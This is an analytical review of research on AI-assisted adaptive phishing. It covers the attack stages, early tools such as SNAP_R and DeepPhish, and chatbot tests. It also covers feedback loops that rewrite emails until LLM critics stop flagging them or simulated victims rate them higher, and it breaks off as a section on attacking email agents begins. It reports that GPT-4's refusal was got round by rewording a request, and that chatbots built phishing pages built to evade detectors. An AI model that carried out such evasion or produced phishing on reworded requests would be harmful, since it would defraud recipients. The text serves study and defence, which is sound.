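# Automated phishing with adaptive AI: evidence on the attacks, their detection and their investigation

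## Phishing and the three ways software can adapt it

Phishing is fraud in which the sender uses a deceptive email, text or call to get the recipient to click a link, pay money, or reveal a password or other data. In generic phishing, the sender sends the same message to many people and relies on a few to respond. Spear phishing targets one particular person, using facts about them. Business email compromise is email fraud in which the sender poses as a colleague, executive or supplier to obtain a payment or data. All of these depend on a pretext, an invented story that gives the recipient a reason to trust the message.

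Tailoring a phishing message used to require a person to read about the recipient before writing. Software can now do much of the reading and writing, and it can also revise a message based on what happens to it. In this report, adaptive phishing means phishing that software changes in response to the target, a filter, or earlier results. Discussions of "AI phishing" often treat these three abilities as one, although the evidence for each differs considerably.

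### The scale of the problem

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts complaints from the public to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. It lists 191,561 complaints of phishing or spoofing (faking a sender's identity) for 2025, more than for any other crime type. Reported losses were $215.8 million, or about $1,100 per complaint. Business email compromise accounted for only 24,768 complaints but $3.05 billion in reported losses, or about $123,000 per complaint.

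The gap exists partly because the centre assigns only one crime type to each complaint. If a thief phishes a password and then uses it to divert a company's payment, the loss may be recorded under business email compromise instead of phishing. The $215.8 million is therefore a poor measure of the losses that begin with phishing. It also leaves out victims who never complained.

Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches at organisations, which the telecoms company and its partners examined from October 2024 to November 2025. Attackers got in through phishing in 16% of them, the same share as a year earlier, through software flaws in 31% and with stolen credentials in 13%. Some of those credentials presumably came from earlier phishing. Verizon counts "pretexting" separately, at 6%. It uses the term for building a trusted relationship through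 an invented scenario, often by voice. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) points out that complaints and confirmed breaches are such different units that the published counts cannot show whether phishing is becoming more targeted.

### One attempt from start to finish

Suppose an attacker wants money from a regional theatre. The attacker picks Marta Lind because the theatre's website names her as the contact for suppliers. (She and the theatre are invented.) A local newspaper has reported that the theatre is repairing its roof and has named the contractor, and Lind's professional profile gives her job title. The attacker uses these facts to make up a pretext, which is that the contractor has a revised document for her to look at. The email must get past the software that screens the theatre's mail. Lind opens it and clicks the link, which leads to a copy of the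 theatre's sign-in page, where she types her password.

The attacker can now read Lind's mailbox and write from her real address. Posing as Lind, the attacker asks a colleague to send the contractor's next payment to a new bank account. The colleague replies with a question, which a person or a program must answer in Lind's manner. The colleague then either makes the payment or phones to check. Many attempts are shorter, and some ask for the payment in the first email and need no link or password.

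Machine learning can take over several of these stages, though not equally well. SNAP_R, a 2016 demonstration tool for Twitter, chose targets by ranking people on how likely they seemed to respond. Large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can then write and summarise on request) have made the clearest difference in gathering facts and writing the pretext. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, built a tool that takes a person's name and affiliation, searches the web, usually reads two to five sources, and writes a profile from which a model composes the email. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, started with only an email address and used local models, which run on the user's own machines, so no outside provider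 keeps records.

Delivering the messages mostly takes ordinary mailing software. Copying a sign-in page takes programming, and *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) examines how far models that write code can do it. A language model can also draft replies in a conversation. In *SoK*, a review of 44 studies, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe a prototype that uses sound and images from augmented-reality glasses to suggest what to say face to face. Receiving and moving the stolen money still takes bank accounts and accomplices, which a language model does not supply.

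Heiding and colleagues use "fully automated" for campaigns that run from information gathering to delivery without human intervention, but human experts wrote the instructions that steer their tool. Czybik and colleagues created the false sender identities in advance. For ethical reasons, they also read every email before it was sent, and removed four. In both projects, people set up the campaign and the software then did the work on each message.

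### Adapting to the target, the detector and the results

Personalisation adapts a message to its target, as the mention of the theatre's roof does. Heiding and colleagues distinguish messages with little or no tailoring, messages that draw on where a person works or studies, and messages that draw on current projects, particular interests and acquaintances. The boundaries are loose. Heiding and colleagues count their own earlier experiment, from 2024, as semi-personalised, whereas Czybik and colleagues list it under generic phishing. More detail does not always help the attacker. Participants in the survey by Francia and colleagues became suspicious when a message got their duties wrong or came through a channel their workplace would not have used.

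Personalisation needs no feedback. The software can write to Lind once and never find out whether she clicked.

Software that adapts to the detector gets its feedback from a machine. A detector is software that classifies a message, link or page as malicious or harmless. An attacker who can run one can test a message against it, change the message and test again before any person sees it. Czybik and colleagues describe an earlier system in which one model writes an email and another criticises it, repeatedly, until the email is no longer flagged. DeepPhish, a 2018 research system, applied a related method to web addresses, learning from ones that had already escaped detection. Passing the detector does not show that a message is persuasive, since filters also pass harmless messages that persuade no one.

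This kind of adaptation can affect an experiment's control group. Heiding and colleagues took the text for theirs from real spam, found that some email programs blocked it, and toned it down by hand until all the programs they tested accepted it. Their baseline is therefore a spam message already adjusted to filters over a few rounds, which matters when other emails are compared with it.

Adaptation to results means keeping what worked on people. It requires a feedback loop, in which messages receive scores that shape the next messages. Clicks are the obvious score, but they are scarce. If one version of an email draws clicks from 4% of recipients and another from 6%, the usual formula for comparing two proportions gives a requirement of roughly 1,900 recipients per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Larger differences require fewer recipients,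 and an attacker may accept weaker evidence than a scientist would. Still, learning from real victims is slower than querying a filter, and each round exposes the campaign to people who may report it. This is one reason researchers have turned to simulated recipients, which respond immediately and can be created in any number.

Most published experiments on people test no adaptation beyond personalisation, and a fair number do not test even that. Czybik and colleagues compared earlier work and found that all five studies with human participants used fixed templates, with a language model writing a message that did not vary from person to person. Their own study of 7,741 university employees adds personalisation but does not revise the emails in response to clicks. Heiding and colleagues describe their tool as self-learning, and it includes a loop that tracks outcomes and can update its instructions.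 But their experiment randomly assigns 101 people to four kinds of email and compares the clicks, so it measures how well the emails worked, not how much the loop would improve them.

### What a language model does, and what it means to improve one

A language model computes how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is to follow a given text. It selects one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. The likelihoods depend on a very large set of numbers called parameters. Developers set these in training, by running the model over a great deal of text and adjusting the numbers to improve its predictions. The parameters then stay fixed in ordinary use. A user supplies instructions, called a prompt, and the model continues from there.

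The model's training data therefore need not include anything about Lind. The surrounding software finds the newspaper story and puts it into the prompt, along with an instruction to write an email that fits the story. Chen and colleagues call this knowledge-augmented generation and distinguish it from fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples and does change the model's parameters.

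The same distinction applies to improving the messages. One way to improve them is to try many prompts, score the messages each produces, and keep and vary the best prompts. Sato, Ohki and Nishigaki (2025), in *Can We End the Cat-and-Mouse Game?*, do this with Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta. Each strategy in their simulation is a passage of written instructions. The model writes messages from it and then, in the role of a victim, rates how likely it would be to click. The program keeps the high-scoring strategies and combines or alters them for the next round. This changes the strategies but not the model, and because the strategies are text, a person can read them or give them to another model.

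Retraining changes a model's parameters, and the result can't simply be read from them. It also requires suitable examples, computing power and access to the model or to a provider's training service. Czybik and colleagues fine-tuned small models that had trouble producing well-structured emails. Their training examples were fictitious profiles and emails written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, so the retraining involved no learning from victims. Retraining and adapting to results can each happen without the other.

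### What studies count as success

In another invented example, an attacker sends 1,000 emails and a filter stops 400. Of the 600 people who receive one, 60 click and 20 of those type a password. A second login check protects 15 of the 20 accounts, so the attacker gets into five. Researchers could correctly report a 60% success rate against the filter, a click rate of 10% of emails delivered or 6% of emails sent, or a compromise rate of 0.5% of emails sent.

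Clicks are the most common measure because they are easy to record: each recipient gets a unique link, and the server logs when somebody opens it. The click rate depends on whether it is calculated from messages sent or delivered. In the study by Czybik and colleagues, the 330 clicks on personalised AI emails were 10.0% of messages sent and 10.4% of those delivered. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* notes that a click is often not enough to compromise a system, because security software checks links and blocks automatic downloads. Counting the people who enter credentials is a closer measure of harm, but it requires a false sign-in page. Neither Czybik and colleagues nor Heiding and colleagues used one; their links led to training material and a survey.

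An employee who reports a phishing message early may allow the security team to warn everyone else, so a campaign with many clicks and a quick report could do less damage than one with fewer clicks and no report. A study that records only clicks will not measure this effect.

Whether a message gets past a detector depends on the software, so a result holds for the detector and settings that the researchers tested. Field experiments often bypass detection. Czybik and colleagues had the university's spam filter let their server through, so their click rate describes messages that the filter did not block. One cannot multiply that rate by a pass rate from another paper to get an overall success rate, because the messages that get past a filter may not be the ones that people believe.

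Other studies measure people's opinions of emails or what they say they would do with them. Francia and colleagues had 180 working adults, who knew the emails were simulated phishing, rate how convincing they were from 0 to 100 and choose between opening the link, investigating, deleting and reporting. In the user study for *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants judged how plausible or suspicious emails seemed. One group saw emails written by a language model and another saw real phishing emails from an industry archive, each mixed with harmless ones. Sato and colleagues simulated the recipient with a language model, so its ratings from 1 to 10 do not measure any person's response.

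Three results for personalised emails written by language models show how much these measures differ. In the study by Heiding and colleagues, 54% of the people who received fully automated emails clicked. They were people around universities who had signed up for what they believed was a study of targeted marketing emails. Czybik and colleagues recorded 10.0% among university staff who had been told to expect a phishing exercise. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, participants chose to open the link in 36.9% of their judgements, but there was no real link to open. The studies differ in their populations, the warnings they gave and what they counted, so the order of the three figures is not evidence of which system writes better emails.

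## Demonstrations from 2016 to 2023

Trials that send AI-written phishing to one group of people and ordinary phishing to another are fairly recent. For several years before them, most of the evidence came from demonstrations, in which researchers built a tool, ran it and reported the results. Demonstrations can show that something is possible, but most of these lack a fair comparison under the same conditions, which is needed to tell whether the automation helped.

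### Honey-Phish and SNAP_R

The first demonstration targeted scammers. In January 2016 Robbie Gallagher, a security engineer at the software company Atlassian, presented Honey-Phish, a program that answered fraudulent emails automatically and put a link in each reply. If the scammer clicked, the linked page recorded details of their browser and internet address. Gallagher hoped to use these details to map where scammers live.

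Gallagher generated the replies with a Markov chain, a table of which words follow which in a sample text, and how often. The program picks a word, chooses the next according to those frequencies, and repeats. A language model also works word by word, but a simple Markov chain takes account of only the current word, so its sentences often become incoherent. Gallagher tried a film script and some old books as sample text before settling on posts from an online personal finance forum, where people write in the first person about money troubles.

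Hackaday's *Shmoocon 2016 Phishing for the Phishers* (2016) reports the first result, two clicks in 41 exchanges with scammers, or 4.9%. Gallagher, in *Where Do the Phishers Live?*, later counted 14 clicks in about 355 exchanges. He gives the rate as 3.38%, but 14 out of 355 is 3.9%. He did not send any scammers a fixed reply written by a person, so the figures cannot show whether the Markov text helped.

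John Seymour and Philip Tully, data scientists at the security company ZeroFOX, blamed the low count on Honey-Phish's clumsy English, so they moved to Twitter, where readers were used to short posts and broken grammar. They presented their tool, SNAP_R (Social Network Automated Phishing with Reconnaissance), at the Black Hat security conference in 2016 and described it in a white paper, *Weaponizing data science for social engineering*.

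SNAP_R first sorted Twitter users into groups using public profile data such as follower counts, account age and the wording of the profile description. It used k-means, which places a chosen number of centre points among the accounts, assigns each account to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its accounts, and repeats until the groups settle. *Generative Models for Spear Phishing Posts on Social Media* (Seymour and Tully, 2018) reports three groups with a silhouette score of 0.71. This score runs from −1 to 1 and rises as accounts sit closer to their own group than to the next one, so it measures how neatly the accounts divide, not how likely their owners are to click. Seymour and Tully picked the group whose members had many followers, long-standing accounts and job titles such as chief executive. They published no click rates for the other two groups, so there is no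 evidence that the sorting found people who were easier to fool.

For each person it selected, the tool counted the words in recent posts, ignored common ones such as prepositions, and took the most frequent word as a topic. It also counted the person's posts by hour of the day and scheduled its own post for a random minute in the busiest hour.

Seymour and Tully gave the tool two ways to write the text. One was a Markov chain built from the target's own posts. This took seconds and worked in any language, but did badly with people who had posted little and could bring up long-outdated subjects. The other was a recurrent neural network, which carries forward a summary of the words so far to help the end of a sentence fit its beginning. Training the network on more than two million tweets took five and a half days on a rented machine at 65 cents an hour, or about $86. The tool then gave the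 network each target's topic as a starting point, so the same trained network worked for every target. Each finished post contained the target's username, the generated text and a shortened link. In the tests, the links led to Google's home page.

In the pilot, Seymour and Tully sent 90 posts to people who had used the hashtag #cat. The slides from their talk, *Weaponizing Data Science for Social Engineering*, give a click rate of 17% after two hours and "between 30% and 66%" after two days.

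The range is so wide because Seymour and Tully could not be sure which visits came from people. The link-shortening service had recorded visits to all 90 links, but programs visit links too. Social networks, for example, automatically open links to check them against lists of malicious sites. Seymour and Tully therefore looked at where the visits came from. Twenty-seven, or 30%, came through Twitter's link service, and they took these to be people using Twitter's website. Another 36% had no known source but came from countries where they thought such programs were unlikely to run. This was a guess, and some of these visits may well have come from bots. The headline of Engadget's *Researcher-created Twitter bot phishes two out of three users* (2016) presented the upper figure as the result.

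Even the 30% is imprecise, because with 90 recipients the 95% confidence interval runs from about 21% to 40%. The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. Seymour and Tully did not send other #cat users a generic post with a link, so the pilot cannot separate the effect of the chosen topic and hour from a general readiness to click. They compared their result with click rates of 5–14% in earlier large campaigns, but those campaigns used email. The Google figure near the top of that range, 13.78%, is also for people who entered credentials on a phishing site, which is a later step than clicking.

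The researchers also ran a two-hour contest between SNAP_R and a person who pasted prepared messages under different hashtags. This is the closest they came to a comparison, and the two published accounts of it are inconsistent.

| | Person | SNAP_R |
|---|---|---|
| Targets, 2016 slides | about 200 | 819 |
| Targets, 2018 paper | 129 | 819 |
| Clicks, both versions | 49 | 275 |
| Click rate from the slides | 24.5% | 33.6% |
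| Click rate from the paper | 38.0% | 33.6% |

In the slides, SNAP_R had a higher click rate than the person, by more than chance would easily produce. In the paper, the person did slightly better, but the gap is small enough to be chance. Seymour and Tully do not explain the change. In both versions, SNAP_R got 5.6 times as many clicks because it reached between four and six times as many people.

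The contest is even harder to interpret because the tool ran without its scheduling feature, and Seymour and Tully write that removing this feature drastically cuts the click rate. Their table also labels the clicks as maximums, which suggests that the counts include the same doubtful visits as the 66% figure.

Large language models have made SNAP_R's way of writing messages obsolete. It had to be used where readers tolerated bad grammar, but a current model can write a full email without grammatical errors. Later experiments, including those by Heiding and colleagues and by Czybik and colleagues, had the controls that SNAP_R's test lacked. Neither of these two chose recipients by how likely they seemed to respond, so SNAP_R's way of choosing targets remains largely untested.

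### DeepPhish and the retrained detector

Two years after SNAP_R, which adapted to its targets, a team led by Alejandro Correa Bahnsen at the security company Cyxtera adapted phishing to a detector. The team already had the detector, a recurrent network that reads a web address character by character and estimates whether it belongs to a phishing site. Checking only the address is quick because the software does not have to load the page. *DeepPhish* reports that the detector was right 98.76% of the time on a dataset of a million legitimate addresses and a million from PhishTank, a public database of reported phishing sites.

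The team then looked for individual attackers in PhishTank. The database does not record who made each address, so they grouped addresses that had similar wording and were on the same hijacked websites. Of about 1.1 million phishing addresses, 0.24% got past the detector. The rate was 0.69% for one presumed attacker with 1,009 addresses and 4.91% for another with 102.

DeepPhish, a second network, learned to predict the next character in addresses that had passed. It generated new address endings, which the team added to the addresses of websites the attacker had already hijacked. The share of addresses that passed rose to 20.90% for the first attacker and 36.28% for the second.

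The starting figures rest on very few cases, since 0.69% of 1,009 is seven addresses and 4.91% of 102 is five. For the first attacker the improvement is about thirtyfold, but it would have been about twentyfold if ten addresses had passed at the start instead of seven. *Phishing detection enhanced through machine learning techniques* (Correa Bahnsen, Torroledo Pena and colleagues, 2021), a patent on the method, describes training the network on the addresses that had passed. If the team did only that, the network had a handful of short examples from each attacker, and its output may have consisted largely of near copies of addresses that the detector was already known to miss. The slides do not give the number of new addresses, which would help in judging this.

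The experiment involved no victims. In the patent, the inventors define three separate goals for an attacker:

- the effectiveness rate, *E* = *n*<sub>E</sub> / *n*<sub>T</sub>, where *n*<sub>T</sub> is the number of addresses generated and *n*<sub>E</sub> the number that get past the detector;
- the success rate, *S* = *n*<sub>S</sub> / *n*<sub>T</sub>, where *n*<sub>S</sub> is the number that actually lead to stolen credentials;
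- the operational efficiency, *e* = *n*<sub>T</sub> / *T*, where *T* is the time spent generating them.

DeepPhish was built to raise *E*. The inventors write that raising *E* sometimes lowers *S*, and vice versa. One generated address ending on the slides is misspelt Portuguese, which might get past the software but still put off a careful reader. The test covered only the address classifier, and a defender who blocks a hijacked website altogether stops every address on it, whatever the ending.

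In the last stage, the team retrained the detector to take account of DeepPhish, and the new version let fewer DeepPhish addresses through. SecurityWeek's *DeepPhish Project Shows Malicious AI is Not as Dangerous as Feared* reports the reduction but not its size. It quotes Correa Bahnsen's conclusion that "anti-phishing technology with AI will always come out on top."

One round of retraining is not enough evidence for "always". The defenders retrained on the attacker's output, but the attacker had no chance to respond. The patent describes a next round, in which the generator is retrained on the addresses that pass the new detector, and the detector is then retrained again. It also mentions an earlier system, Deep DGA, that ran several such rounds with invented domain names for malware. The generator got more names past the detector in each round, and the detector improved after each round.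 Retraining can also cause problems for defenders if the new detector starts to block harmless addresses, and SecurityWeek gives no figure for that either.

In 2018, Correa Bahnsen thought spear phishing would be much harder to automate than generating phishing web addresses. An attacker would need a large set of labelled examples showing which messages had worked on which people, and he told SecurityWeek that only an organisation with vast resources could manage it. Large language models removed most of that obstacle because they can write a tailored message without any examples of successful phishing. Later systems still use DeepPhish's feedback method but apply it to the text of emails, and some replace the detector's output with ratings from simulated victims.

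### Chatbots in 2023

By 2023 one person could do what Correa Bahnsen had expected to require great resources. Hazell (2023), in *Spear Phishing with Large Language Models*, produced individual emails for more than 600 British members of parliament. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, wrote a short program to download the Wikipedia page of every member elected in 2019. The older GPT-3.5 condensed each page into a biography, and the models wrote emails from the biographies. Hazell had no formal background in cybersecurity and finished the work in a few hours. Each email cost less than a cent with GPT-3.5 and a few cents with more advanced models.

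Hazell sent none of the emails, so the study has no click rate, and the evidence for their quality is Hazell's own reading of samples. GPT-3, the oldest model in the comparison, wrote something close to a form letter. GPT-4 included details of the member's career and family background. Hazell concedes that parts of the emails sound exaggerated or contrived. At its best, a model that anybody could download did about as well as GPT-3.5, but some of its emails were poor or irrelevant.

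Members of parliament are an easy case for this kind of research because each has a Wikipedia page that describes their career and interests in one place. Most people have no such page, and the later tools by Heiding and colleagues and by Czybik and colleagues addressed this harder case.

Hazell also tested the models' safeguards. GPT-4's training led it to refuse a plain request for a spear phishing email, but Hazell got round this by rewording the request. Hazell argues that such refusals will always be weak, because a request for a phishing email can look just like a request for a marketing email. Hazell would prefer that providers monitor how customers use their models and ban those who misuse them, but acknowledges that this only works while the best models run on a provider's servers.

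Saha Roy, Thota and colleagues, in *From Chatbots to Phishbots?*, tested four commercial chatbots more systematically: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard. All four produced phishing pages and emails, although they refused requests that openly stated the purpose. Three computer science students with different levels of security knowledge wrote the prompts for the pages, and the least experienced did about as well as the specialist. All three could program, so the result does not extend to people with no technical background.

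The researchers then had the chatbots write their own prompts and used these to make 320 test pages, 80 from each chatbot. The pages were of eight types, seven of them designed to avoid detection. The three students checked whether each page had every function the prompt asked for. Summing their scores gives 72 complete pages out of 80 for GPT-4, 65 for GPT-3.5, 64 for Claude and 41 for Bard. Ordinary phishing pages, the simplest type, were nearly always complete.

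Saha Roy and colleagues put the AI-generated pages online with 320 human-designed pages and reported them all to three services that collect phishing reports. They then checked every hour, for up to seven days, how many of about 80 detection tools flagged each page. Overall they found no statistically significant difference between the two sets, although the tools caught Bard's evasive pages more often. This doesn't show that the two sets are equally hard to detect, because the test could have missed a real difference. The researchers also made some of the human-designed pages themselves, because one type was too rare to collect. The pages captured no data and were not sent to victims, so the comparison shows only how security tools responded to pages that had already been reported.

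Their test of emails provides even less evidence about victims. Saha Roy and colleagues collected 2,109 real phishing emails and had GPT-4 write a prompt for recreating each one. All four chatbots then wrote emails from these prompts, and the researchers scored how closely they matched the originals. One of the scores, BLEU, ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how many short sequences of words two texts share. GPT-4 scored highest at 0.54 and Bard lowest at 0.46. A more convincing email in new words would score much lower than an exact copy, which would score 1. GPT-4 may also have led partly because it wrote the prompts. The emails were generic, since the test used no personal facts about recipients.

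Saha Roy and colleagues reported their findings to the three companies, and Google acknowledged a severe problem. They also built a detector for malicious prompts. The chatbots they tested are now several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. Newer research on phishing pages covers coding agents, which write and assemble whole programs instead of fragments that a person must put together.

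*Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment with 112 recruited participants. Between 19% and 28% of a control group clicked on generic phishing emails, compared with 30–44% of those who received emails written by GPT. Reuters and Harvard later asked several popular chatbots for phishing emails and sent them to 108 volunteers. According to The Digital Insider's *Why AI phishing detection will define cybersecurity in 2026* (2025), 11% of the volunteers clicked.

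## Simulations that improve messages through feedback

DeepPhish learned from web addresses that a detector had let through. Since 2024, researchers have built similar feedback loops for whole messages. These loops keep whatever raises a message's score, whether or not it would persuade a person, so what they can show depends largely on how the messages are scored. Some systems use a model that plays a victim, others use a model that plays a spam filter, and one scores messages by how its actual target, an email agent, responds.

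### A genetic algorithm and a simulated victim

In the simulation by Sato and colleagues, a small version of Llama 3.1 writes the messages and then rates them in the role of the victim. The simulation uses a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection, with a population of 15 written strategies. In each generation, the model writes three short social media messages from every strategy, each with a link to an invented Amazon product page. As the victim, it writes out its reasoning and then rates each message from 1 to 10. A strategy's score, *v*, is the average of its three ratings.

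The program then builds the next 15 strategies. It copies the best three unchanged and chooses parents for the other 12 by roulette-wheel selection, which gives each strategy a chance of being chosen proportional to its fitness. Nine of the 12 come from crossover, in which the model reads two parents and writes a strategy that combines parts of both. The other three come from mutation, in which the program draws one of 250 psychological theories at random and the model rewrites a parent to include it.

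The fitness of a strategy is 1.4<sup>*v*</sup> rather than *v* itself, so a one-point lead in rating always makes a strategy 1.4 times as likely to become a parent. A strategy that averages 8 has a fitness of 1.4<sup>8</sup> ≈ 14.76, and one that averages 5 has a fitness of 1.4<sup>5</sup> ≈ 5.38, so the first is 2.74 times as likely to become a parent. The ratio would be the same for strategies rated 5 and 2. If fitness were equal to the rating, the strategy rated 8 would be only 8/5 = 1.6 times as likely as the one rated 5. Selection would also weaken as the population improved, because a one-point lead would matter less between 8 and 9 than between 2 and 3.

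Against a victim with no knowledge of phishing, the median strategy's rating rose from about 4.6 in the first generation to 7.0 in the thirtieth. The first generation is a reasonable baseline because the model wrote those strategies without any feedback.

The researchers repeated the run with two better-informed simulated victims. One had advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in its instructions, including five warning signs of a scam, and the other had a description of 16 psychological techniques used in online fraud. In both runs the ratings still rose, but much less than before. Against the victim with the official advice, the strategies gradually moved away from the listed warning signs. These simulated victims apply what they are taught more reliably than most people do, because the model has the advice in front of it for every message, while an employee may have last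 seen it in a training course a year ago.

In a further run, the model also revised the victim's knowledge after each generation to cover the ten highest-rated messages. The average rating fell sharply between the second and fourth generations, recovered, dipped again around the seventeenth and rose from the twenty-fourth. The victim's knowledge settled into a stable and rather general guideline, while the strategies kept changing. Sato and colleagues see this as the attacker's real advantage, because a defender must cover every approach and an attacker needs only one that works. But the simulation builds in that advantage, since the attacker keeps 15 strategies while the victim has a single summary, no spam filter and no colleague to ask.

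A more basic weakness of the scoring is that the same model writes and judges the messages. A strategy can score well by suiting the way Llama judges, and some of the strategies the loop kept seem to have done so. Sato and colleagues concede that part of a typical late strategy may be meaningless, yet the message written from it scored 7. They did not test the strategies on a second model or on people, and they describe the effect on people as uncertain.

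### Critics in place of a filter

*SpearBot* (Qi, Luo and colleagues, 2024) scores emails by whether other models recognise them as phishing. GPT-4 writes an email to an invented student or employee. Three critics (GPT-4 again, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-3.5) each classify it as phishing or not and give reasons. If any critic classifies it as phishing, GPT-4 revises the email using those reasons. The process ends when the email passes all three critics or after ten rounds. Only 11% of the emails passed all three at the first attempt.

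To test what the critics contributed, Qi and colleagues ran versions of the system against a detector, which was GPT-4 with four example emails in its instructions. It caught 70.3% of emails written without critics, 59.4% with GPT-4 as the only critic and 45.0% with all three. The feedback made the emails harder to detect, but GPT-4 was the writer, a critic and the detector, so part of the drop may reflect emails tailored to GPT-4's own judgments. Detectors trained on older email collections caught only 1% to 22%. Qi and colleagues do not report how those detectors did on emails written without critics, so the failures may come from the age of the training data, much of which dates from before 2009, and have little to do with the feedback.

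A loop like this can also succeed by making an email harmless. Three graduate students checked 100 of the finished emails and judged between 89% and 95% of them to be phishing, so most had kept their purpose. This also means trained readers looking for phishing could usually recognise it.

Qi and colleagues then asked 20 people with a background in cybersecurity to rate emails from 0 (very dangerous) to 4 (very safe). SpearBot's emails averaged 2.2, and 1998–2008 phishing emails from a fraud collection averaged 1.3. The age of the older emails favours SpearBot in this comparison. The questionnaire included no emails written without critics, so it cannot show whether the feedback made the emails more convincing to people. SpearBot's emails addressed invented people, so no rater read one about themselves.

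The phishing evolution framework in *PEEK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) rewards nearly the opposite quality, how clearly an email resembles phishing. The paper, which shares some authors with the *SoK* review, uses the framework to generate realistic phishing emails for training detectors. In a generative adversarial network, a version of Llama 3.1 writes emails while a second model tries to tell them from real ones, and both improve as they compete. ChatGPT then scores each email's resemblance to phishing from 0 to 10, and the framework keeps those that pass. An analysis of unusual emails supplies topics for the next cycle, and the team ran two cycles.

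Ordinary fine-tuning on real phishing emails raised the share of usable emails from 21.4% with the unmodified Llama to 80.6%, and the contest between the two models raised it to 84.8%. A high score here means that ChatGPT recognised the email as phishing, which in SpearBot would have sent the email back for revision.

### Simulated conversations

In a conversation, unlike in a single email, an attacker can use each reply to adjust the next message. *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations* (Kumarage, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) studies this with SE-VSim, a simulation in which one model poses as a recruiter, a funding agency or a journalist and tries to obtain personal details, financial information or intellectual property. Another model plays a victim whose personality is described in words, using the five traits common in psychology, such as agreeableness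 and conscientiousness. The researchers produced 1,350 conversations of ten turns each, 900 with a malicious aim and 450 without. The attacker adapts to the victim's replies within a conversation but learns nothing from one conversation to the next.

Two people and GPT-4o mini labelled each malicious conversation as unsuccessful, partly successful or highly successful. Partly successful meant that the attacker had won some trust without getting the information. The three raters' agreement was high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.80 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). This shows that they could tell what had happened in the conversations, but not whether a real person would have replied in the same way.

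Kumarage and colleagues argue that their simulation is realistic by comparing its results with earlier research on personality. Highly conscientious simulated victims were more vulnerable when the attacker appeared official, and the researchers cite work that found conscientious people readily follow rules. But the same paper also cites studies that link *low* conscientiousness to falling for phishing. Agreement with the literature is weak evidence if the literature supports either result. A language model may also portray agreeable people as trusting because its training text describes them that way. The researchers acknowledge that their simulated victims do not account for digital literacy or the stress of the situation, and that the models may hallucinate or be sycophantic.

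*From Trust to Compromise* (2026) addresses a different problem with such simulations, which is how to decide when an attack has succeeded. It counts a conversation as successful only when the simulated victim takes a concrete step, such as entering credentials on a malicious site. This removes the need to judge a vague outcome like trust, but the victim is still a model.

### Whether a model's rating predicts what people do

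None of these studies checked a simulated victim's ratings against clicks by people who had received the same phishing messages. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), a set of security tests applied to Meta's Llama 3, also used models as phishing victims and called the results "more approximate than well-designed human participant studies." The nearest evidence on how much more approximate they are comes from related tasks.

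Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, compared simulated people with the results of 15 published human studies. They tested 12 models on 30 measures, including attitudes to privacy and whether people disclose more on a casual website than on a formal one. Every model's average score was between 50 and 64 out of 100. Newer and larger models were not reliably better, so a stronger model will not necessarily simulate a phishing victim better. None of the measures covered responses to phishing.

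Some settings scored above 95 on measures of behaviour, but the formula for these scores uses the ratio between two conditions in the simulation and ignores the size of the difference among people. If 70% of simulated people disclose something on the casual site and 50% on the formal one, the score is about 54, even if real people disclosed it at the same rates. A score above 95 requires the behaviour to be more than 60 times as common in one condition as in the other. A high score can therefore come from a simulation that gets the direction of an effect right but greatly exaggerates its size, which would mislead anyone using simulated victims to estimate how much a change to an email matters.

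In *Towards Neural Network based Cognitive Models of Dynamic Decision-Making by Humans*, Chen, Chirra and colleagues (2024) tried to predict how people would judge emails from their earlier answers. They used data from 297 people who had each judged 60 emails as phishing or harmless. GPT-3.5 received each person's most relevant past answers, but its predictions were about as good for people who judged well as for those who judged badly. The researchers concluded that it relied more on its own knowledge of phishing than on the person it was meant to imitate. A Llama model fine-tuned on the human answers did best. Given 50 earlier answers per person, it predicted the answers of accurate people better than those of inaccurate ones. This is a problem for phishing research, because attackers hope to reach the people who misjudge emails. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and judging emails in a study is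 different from deciding whether to click while busy with something else.

Outside security, *What Would GPT Click* (2026) compared models with people in 12 studies of where users first click on a page. Both the simulated clicks and the models' stated reasons for them were often misleading. Assigning the model a persona or asking it to reason step by step made only superficial differences. Sato and colleagues rely on step-by-step reasoning, and Kumarage and colleagues on personas. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of how researchers validate such simulations, lists a comparison of models with 3,200 participants of 16 identities. According to its title, that comparison found that models can "misportray and flatten identity groups."

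An optimiser can still benefit from a poor simulation, because it only needs messages ranked roughly as people would rank them. Suppose that ratings and real persuasiveness both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of *r*. Picking the top-rated of 15 messages then raises real persuasiveness by about 1.74 × *r* standard deviations on average. That is about half a standard deviation if *r* = 0.3, and nothing if *r* = 0, however high the ratings climb. The studies above did not measure *r* for phishing messages. It may also fall during a run, because the messages that survive many generations are the most likely to exploit quirks in the scorer.

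Researchers could use results from past studies to estimate how well a simulated victim predicts real clicks, without sending any new phishing. Czybik and colleagues found that university staff clicked on personalised emails almost three times as often as on generic ones, so a simulated victim that rated the two kinds about equally would be inaccurate. If it ranked many such emails in the order of their real click rates, that would be some evidence that its ratings can be trusted.

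### Optimising against email agents

The problem largely disappears when the intended victim is software. An email agent is an AI system that reads a mailbox and acts on messages for its owner. Researchers can test such an agent directly, as *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) did in October 2026 with a loop called PhishOpt.

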